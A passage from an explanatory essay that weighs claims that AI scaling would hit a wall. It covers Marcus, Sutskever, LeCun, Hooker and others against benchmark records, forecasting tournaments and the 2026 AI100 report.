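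However, a better harness would not help every old model much. GPT-4 could handle only short texts and had no training in long reasoning, so it would probably make poor use of the tools that current agents rely on.

### GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 at release and later

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Models of that size are now among the smallest that developers publish. OpenAI's caution made more sense in 2019 than it may seem to now, because GPT-2 wrote far more coherent text than earlier programs and nobody yet knew how people would use it.

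GPT-3 caused a lot of excitement in the summer of 2020, as early users posted programs and essays it had written. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the hype "way too much" and said that the model still made very silly mistakes. Even at the height of GPT-3's reputation, anyone who tried it for long enough could see its faults, so not all criticism of old models comes from comparing them with their successors.

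Assessments of GPT-4 changed sharply. In March 2023, Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft argued in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* that it could reasonably be considered an early, incomplete version of AGI. A year later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview that GPT-4 "kind of sucks" compared with where the technology needed to be. Both sides had an interest in their claims, since Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and Altman had newer models to promote.

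Bubeck and colleagues compared GPT-4 with earlier systems and with people, while Altman compared it with the systems he expected to come next. The ECI supports the first comparison, since GPT-4 scored well above every other model then available. But by April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in its family, scored almost five points higher than GPT-4.

### When is a model good enough?

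If most users can hardly tell the newest models from those of nine months ago, they may have little reason to pay for the next model. In *When will language models be good enough?*, the computer scientist Colin Raffel (2026) compares language models with passenger aircraft. Aircraft had been getting faster and larger for years before Boeing developed the 747 in the 1960s, and many people expected supersonic travel to follow. Supersonic aircraft worked, but they were expensive and noisy, and crossing the Atlantic in half the time was not worth the extra cost. Sixty years later, airliners still look much like the 747.

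Raffel asks whether the same will happen to scaling. Training costs keep multiplying, but many uses need only modest ability. Someone who wants a taco recipe doesn't need a model that can solve an open problem in mathematics. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance also halves roughly every eight months, so in two years, training a model that matches one that is good enough today should take only an eighth of the compute.

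One of Raffel's examples comes from the programmer Simon Willison, who asked Fable to fix a small bug in a user interface. The model built its own system for running the app and taking screenshots, then fixed the bug by changing two lines. Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better. He concludes that in some cases greater capability mainly lets people be lazy, and that careful design around a smaller model could achieve as much. His guess about the weaker model is plausible, but he doesn't report testing one on the same bug.

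Arena's prices give Raffel some support. In its comparison of models by cost, the open model GLM-5.3-Flash had 1,475 points at $0.21 per million tokens, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,505 at $20. With that gap, users would choose Opus 4.6's answer about 54% of the time, for roughly 95 times the price. Few people would think that worthwhile for ordinary conversation.

The case is weaker for long or difficult work. Fable 5.2's large lead in coding suggests that users who give models whole projects still notice an improvement. What Raffel calls laziness may also save a company a lot of money, because it no longer has to pay people to build special tools or supervise each step. The aircraft comparison works only if people know in advance what they want. A faster flight still takes a passenger to the same city, but a model that can work alone for a week may be useful for jobs that nobody would have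 given to its predecessor.

Models will therefore become good enough for different users at different times. Such a limit would come from demand rather than the technology. Leading models would also be overtaken less often, since a company has little reason to replace its leading model every few weeks if most customers are content with it.

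## How have predictions that scaling would stop working fared?

Predictions that AI would hit a wall are older than today's large language models. They often combine the claim that progress will stall with the claim that more pre-training alone will not be enough to keep up the pace or to reach AGI. The second claim can be true even if the first is false, because developers may find other ways to improve their models.

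### Gary Marcus's wall

The psychologist Gary Marcus is the best-known critic of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. In early 2018, before OpenAI released its first GPT model, Marcus wrote in *Deep Learning* that the method "may well be approaching a wall", and said he had anticipated this in 2012. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Case Against Deep-Learning Hype* (2018), the paper listed ten problems with the method, including its need for huge amounts of data and its failure to generalise.

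Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022) made famous the idea that scaling would stop working. The text is more cautious than the title. In it, Marcus wrote that deep learning "may already be running into scaling limits" and was perhaps approaching diminishing returns. He argued that scaling laws are only observations that might stop holding, and that predicting words is not the same as understanding them. He also wrote that research on models larger than GPT-3 had shown scaling beginning to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

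Models soon got better at reasoning. In December 2021 DeepMind had reported that scaling up to Gopher's size improved performance less in mathematics and logic than in other subjects. Nineteen days after Marcus's essay appeared, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that Gopher was much too large for the amount of text DeepMind had trained it on. In April 2022 Google's PaLM solved more than half of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K when prompted to write out its working. By November 2026, according to Zvi's *AI #196*, Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in a form that a computer can check.

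Truthfulness fits the essay better. Three years later, GPT-4.5 still gave false answers to 37% of SimpleQA's questions.

Marcus also deserves some credit for the remedy he proposed, a hybrid of neural networks and symbol manipulation, the rule-based processing behind ordinary software. His main example was a 2021 contest to play the dungeon game NetHack, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best neural networks by three to one. Current models use symbolic tools, including programs they write and run and the proof checker Lean. In 2025 Marcus argued that OpenAI's o3, which can run code while it reasons, had vindicated hybrid systems. But developers also kept scaling the transformers that use these tools, so the success of hybrids is not evidence that scaling had reached its limits.

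Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. The essay did argue that, and nobody has refuted it. But it also suggested that deep learning was already near its limits, and developments over the next four years counted heavily against that claim.

He did better with a forecast that had a deadline. In March 2024 he predicted that by the end of the year there would be seven to ten models at GPT-4's level, price wars, no robust solution to false statements, and no massive advance, with GPT-5 either missing or disappointing. Most of this came true, and GPT-5 did not appear until August 2025. The prediction of "no massive advance" is doubtful, because the record on the ECI rose by about 16 points during 2024, mostly due to OpenAI's first reasoning models in the last four months.

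### The reports of November 2024

In November 2024, The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters reported that the largest new models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic improved on earlier ones by less than the companies had hoped. Tech Brew's *Top AI models may have hit a wall* reported that the companies had nearly run out of human-written training data, that rising costs were bringing disappointing results, and that energy shortages had set back training. Sam Altman replied on social media that "there is no wall".

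The reports seem to have been right about the models. OpenAI's disappointing one, code-named Orion, became GPT-4.5, which the company soon withdrew. But as a forecast for the whole field, the reports were soon outdated. About six weeks after the first report, OpenAI announced o3, which scored 75.7% on the original ARC-AGI puzzles within a set budget and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. GPT-4o had scored about 5%.

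Sophie Lebrecht, chief operating officer of the Allen Institute for AI, told Tech Brew at the time that pre-training performance looked saturated but that post-training still had plenty of room to improve. She was right about post-training, but her view of pre-training now looks too pessimistic because OpenAI's pre-training loss fell steeply in 2026.

### Sutskever and the end of pre-training

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and left in 2024 to start the company Safe Superintelligence. At the NeurIPS conference that December, he said that pre-training as people then knew it would "unquestionably end". He reasoned that compute keeps growing while data does not, because there is only one internet, and he compared data to fossil fuel. He named AI agents, synthetic data and test-time compute as possible successors.

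A year later, Sutskever described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him as saying that the field was now back in an age of research, "just with big computers". Many people took this to mean that scaling was over. He then clarified that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that something important would still be missing.

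He thinks models lack the human ability to generalise. His example was a model that does very well in programming contests but introduces a second bug when asked to fix one, then brings back the first when told about the second.

Sutskever therefore rejected the claim that progress would stall and argued only that current methods would not be enough. So far the evidence fits this fairly well. Developers did turn to reasoning and synthetic data, although they also continued pre-training, and OpenAI's pre-training improved. His claim about generalisation is harder to check, because a model that fails at one kind of task today may succeed after more training on similar tasks. His company also depends on investors believing that new ideas are necessary.

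### The reaction to GPT-5

OpenAI set very high expectations for GPT-5, and Altman compared using it to talking with an expert with a doctorate in any subject. The model came out in August 2025. Landymore reported in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* that many users found it worse to talk to than the model it replaced, and that its benchmark gains looked marginal. A fault in the software that chose which version of GPT-5 answered each question also made it seem less capable on the first day. Commentators again asked whether progress was ending.

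The size of GPT-5's apparent improvement depended on which earlier model it was compared with. It scored 2.9 ECI points more than o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. At 14 points a year, we would expect a gain of about 4.3 points, and the 1.4-point shortfall is well within the measurement error. GPT-5's gain over GPT-4o, which most ChatGPT users had been using, was about seven times its gain over o3.

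OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, so GPT-5's reception was a poor test of scaling, though some people took it as evidence that scaling had failed.

Landymore reports that Google's Gemini 3 restored some confidence that November. But new models can still disappoint people while improving on tests. In *AI #197*, from December 2026, Zvi judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways, and he continued to use mainly Claude Opus 5.5.

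### Did progress stall, and was pre-training enough?

The table shows how far the ECI record rose in the year after each of these episodes.

| Episode | Record at the time | Record a year later | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press reports, November 2024 | 136.6 | at least 150.0 | at least 13.4 |
| Sutskever's talk, December 2024 | 142.7 | 155.1 | 12.4 |
| Reaction to GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | 162.5 | 12.5 |
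| Sutskever on the age of research, November 2025 | about 153 | at least 167 | about 14 or more |

Predictions of a stall within a year were wrong each time, at least for the tasks that benchmarks measure. However, the four rows are not independent tests, because their periods overlap and reasoning models drove most of the gains in all of them. The table also can't be used to disprove a prediction of a stall that gives no date.

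The claim about pre-training has a mixed record, partly because people disagree about what pre-training was supposed to achieve on its own. Developers needed reasoning models to reach the later pace of progress, but GPT-4.5 showed that pre-training had not stopped working.

All the leading companies now combine pre-training with RL, so whether pre-training alone could lead to AGI may never be tested. Even before they did this, few of them relied on pre-training completely. For example, OpenAI used human feedback to turn a pre-trained model into the first version of ChatGPT in 2022.

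### Forecasts that promised too much

Optimists about AI have also been wrong about timing. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years. In early 2022 Marcus pointed out that AI had not replaced a single radiologist. Hinton conceded in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and been wrong about the timing, but not about the direction. Marcus later defended his own essay in a similar way. Both men may turn out to be right about the broad idea, but their forecasts were still wrong about the timing.

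Elon Musk predicted in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. By the end of that year it was not, in any common sense of "smarter", since models still failed at many things most people find easy.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and essentially all of it in twelve. That October, Google said AI was writing nearly half of its new code. Amodei said the 90% figure was by then true within Anthropic, but his forecast had not been limited to Anthropic.

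Some bold forecasts came true. In 2021 Altman wrote that computer programs that can think would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years. Marcus quoted this prediction in his essay as an example of overconfidence. Chatbots now do both every day, although people still dispute how good the advice is and whether the programs think.

### Forecasters and benchmarks

Forecasting tournaments are a better test than famous quotations because everyone answers the same questions, with a fixed date and a stated way to settle them. In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI benchmark scores for June 2022. They expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition math problems, but it scored 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best score was 67.5%. They overestimated how well image classifiers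 would withstand deliberately misleading images, predicting a score of 70.4% when the best system reached 66.6%.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022, with similar results. Participants included AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in earlier tournaments). The institute later checked how much probability each group had given to the outcomes that occurred.

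| Benchmark | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four, and the experts were less surprised. But better language models raised all four scores, so the results are better evidence of one big surprise than of four separate mistakes. They also cover tasks with clear answers, on which AI has improved most. Given this record, forecasters should expect benchmark scores to rise faster than most people predict, but should be less confident about robots or the number of radiologists.

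### Yann LeCun and other architectures

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says that scaling large language models will not lead to human-level AI. One of his earlier examples, from January 2022, was that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when you push the table. OpenAI's models were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

His strongest argument today is about how much experience it takes to learn. Transformer contrasts a teenager who learns to drive in 50 hours with Waymo's self-driving system, which has covered more than 200 million miles. At 30 miles an hour, the teenager would cover 1,500 miles, so Waymo's system has driven about 130,000 times as far. This comparison exaggerates a real gap, because the teenager has already spent years learning to see and move, and Waymo has kept adding miles since its cars became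 good enough to carry passengers.

LeCun's alternative is JEPA, an architecture that predicts a compressed description of what will happen next instead of every word or pixel. The aim is to give AI systems a world model, a model of how actions lead to results, that they could use to plan. A robot running one version, Meta's V-JEPA 2, could move unfamiliar objects on command. LeCun has since started a company, AMI Labs, to develop the idea.

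So far, such planning works only for fairly short, specific tasks. As Transformer also points out, there is little hard evidence that scaling will soon stop working, so large language models may reach a given level of ability before the alternatives do. The proofs about what transformers can compute in a single pass also don't show that LeCun's approach would do better.

### Sara Hooker and the slow death of scaling

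In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the link between training compute and performance has become weak and unpredictable. She points to small models that beat much larger ones released about a year earlier. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, for example, outperformed Falcon, a 2023 model with 180 billion. She also notes that scaling laws predict loss much better than they predict what a model will be able to do. Hooker expects more progress from better data, computation when a model is used, and systems that adapt through interaction.

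The example is weaker evidence against scaling than it appears from the parameter counts. Llama 3 had about 1/22 as many parameters as Falcon, but Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon. By the usual formula for training compute (6 × parameters × tokens), Llama 3 took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon about 4 × 10^24. Llama 3 therefore used about a fifth of the compute, which is still a big improvement for models released seven months apart.

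This supports Hooker's argument that size is a poor guide to ability and that better methods can replace a lot of compute, but it doesn't show that more compute has stopped helping developers who already use the best methods. Meta's 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was better than the small one. Hooker has founded a company, Adaption Labs, that is betting on smaller, adaptive systems.

### Marcus and Altman on a new architecture

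In early 2026 Altman said he would bet that an undiscovered architecture could be as big a gain as transformers were over LSTMs, the older networks that read text one token at a time. Marcus's *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* calls this a major retreat, because Altman had claimed fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Marcus concludes that spending trillions on data centres makes no sense.

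Altman's remark is some evidence that he no longer considers the transformer the best possible design. But a better architecture could exist even if the current one hasn't reached its limit. Kaplan's team found in 2020 that LSTMs also improved as developers made them larger. Transformers replaced LSTMs because they made much better use of long texts. Altman also suggested using AI to help find the new architecture, so he seems to expect existing models to help. A new design might need just as many data centres as the transformer.

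Marcus has a stronger case when he says that scaling has not led to AGI so far. Investors who were promised AGI have reason to ask when it will arrive. But this doesn't show that scaling will never lead to AGI, since any method that eventually does will not have done so before then.

### Those who see no levelling off

Amodei argues that scaling is still working and that RL now improves models as steadily as pre-training did. He is concerned enough about the pace to call for new laws, most recently in *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2*, which Zvi describes. The best argument for his view is that, since 2024, further gains have followed each supposed wall. The weakness is that these gains have required inputs that multiply every year, and nobody knows how long companies can afford that. Outsiders also can't check much of Anthropic's internal evidence.

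Stanford HAI, which has less at stake commercially, reached a similar conclusion in its 2026 AI Index: "AI capability is not plateauing. It is accelerating" (quoted in Banyan Hill's *AI Progress Is Still Accelerating*). One of its main examples is SWE-bench Verified, where scores rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026). This example is poor evidence because OpenAI found faulty tests and leaked solutions in the benchmark, but the broader conclusion that progress had not levelled off does not depend on it.

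Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, told The Guardian a few months after GPT-5's release that hitting a wall was a "clear possibility". He said researchers might meet a difficulty that they don't foresee and can't solve quickly. But he called this a minority scenario and thought continued progress more likely, as Landymore reports.

Bengio also warned that a stall could cause a financial crash, since many investors expect progress to continue at the current pace. David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital thinks only AGI could justify the spending planned for the next decade. The technology analyst Benedict Evans disagrees, noting that the oil and gas industry spends about $600 billion a year and that AI can be very valuable without being AGI. If Cahn is right, even a short pause in progress could become a long one, because companies would lose the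 money they need for larger training runs.

### The AI100 report and the survey of researchers

The third five-yearly report from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), *AI Goes Mainstream*, came out on 10 November 2026. Its panel of 12 experts, chaired by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years. But according to *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026), the panel says that new, high-quality data is now running short and that compute for frontier models costs too much. It expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

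Constantin's headline goes further than the report's own summary, which says that scaling is "running into data and compute constraints". The report also concludes that, if the current pace continues, the next five years should be as surprising as the last five (Smith, 2026, *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*). The panel therefore does not predict a stall. Its report is compatible with the AI Index, which measures what models can do, because the panel's warning is about the data and compute that developers can get and afford.

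The panel makes a good case about cost. It finds that AI is "not yet paying its way" and sees no effect in macroeconomic data or companies' returns. Constantin adds that US voters had just rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. The case about data is less clear because OpenAI's pre-training losses fell. Hooker was a member of the panel, so its preference for smaller models and better algorithms is not entirely independent support for her essay.

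Earlier panels were cautious too. The 2021 panel praised "remarkable progress" in its report but said AI remained far short of human-like intelligence, according to InfoWorld's *The way we AI now*. Wooldridge planned to use a talk about the new report to examine why even insiders had underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026).

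The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed a wider group and published the results in March 2025. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. About two thirds of the respondents worked at universities, where few people can train the largest models, but they also had less financial interest in the answer than people at AI companies.

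The survey shows that doubts like Marcus's and LeCun's are common among researchers, but not that most researchers expected progress to stall, because its question was about reaching AGI. The answers also depend on what respondents counted as a current approach. Reasoning models had been available for only six months when the survey came out, so one respondent might have included RL on reasoning tasks while another thought only of larger pre-training runs.
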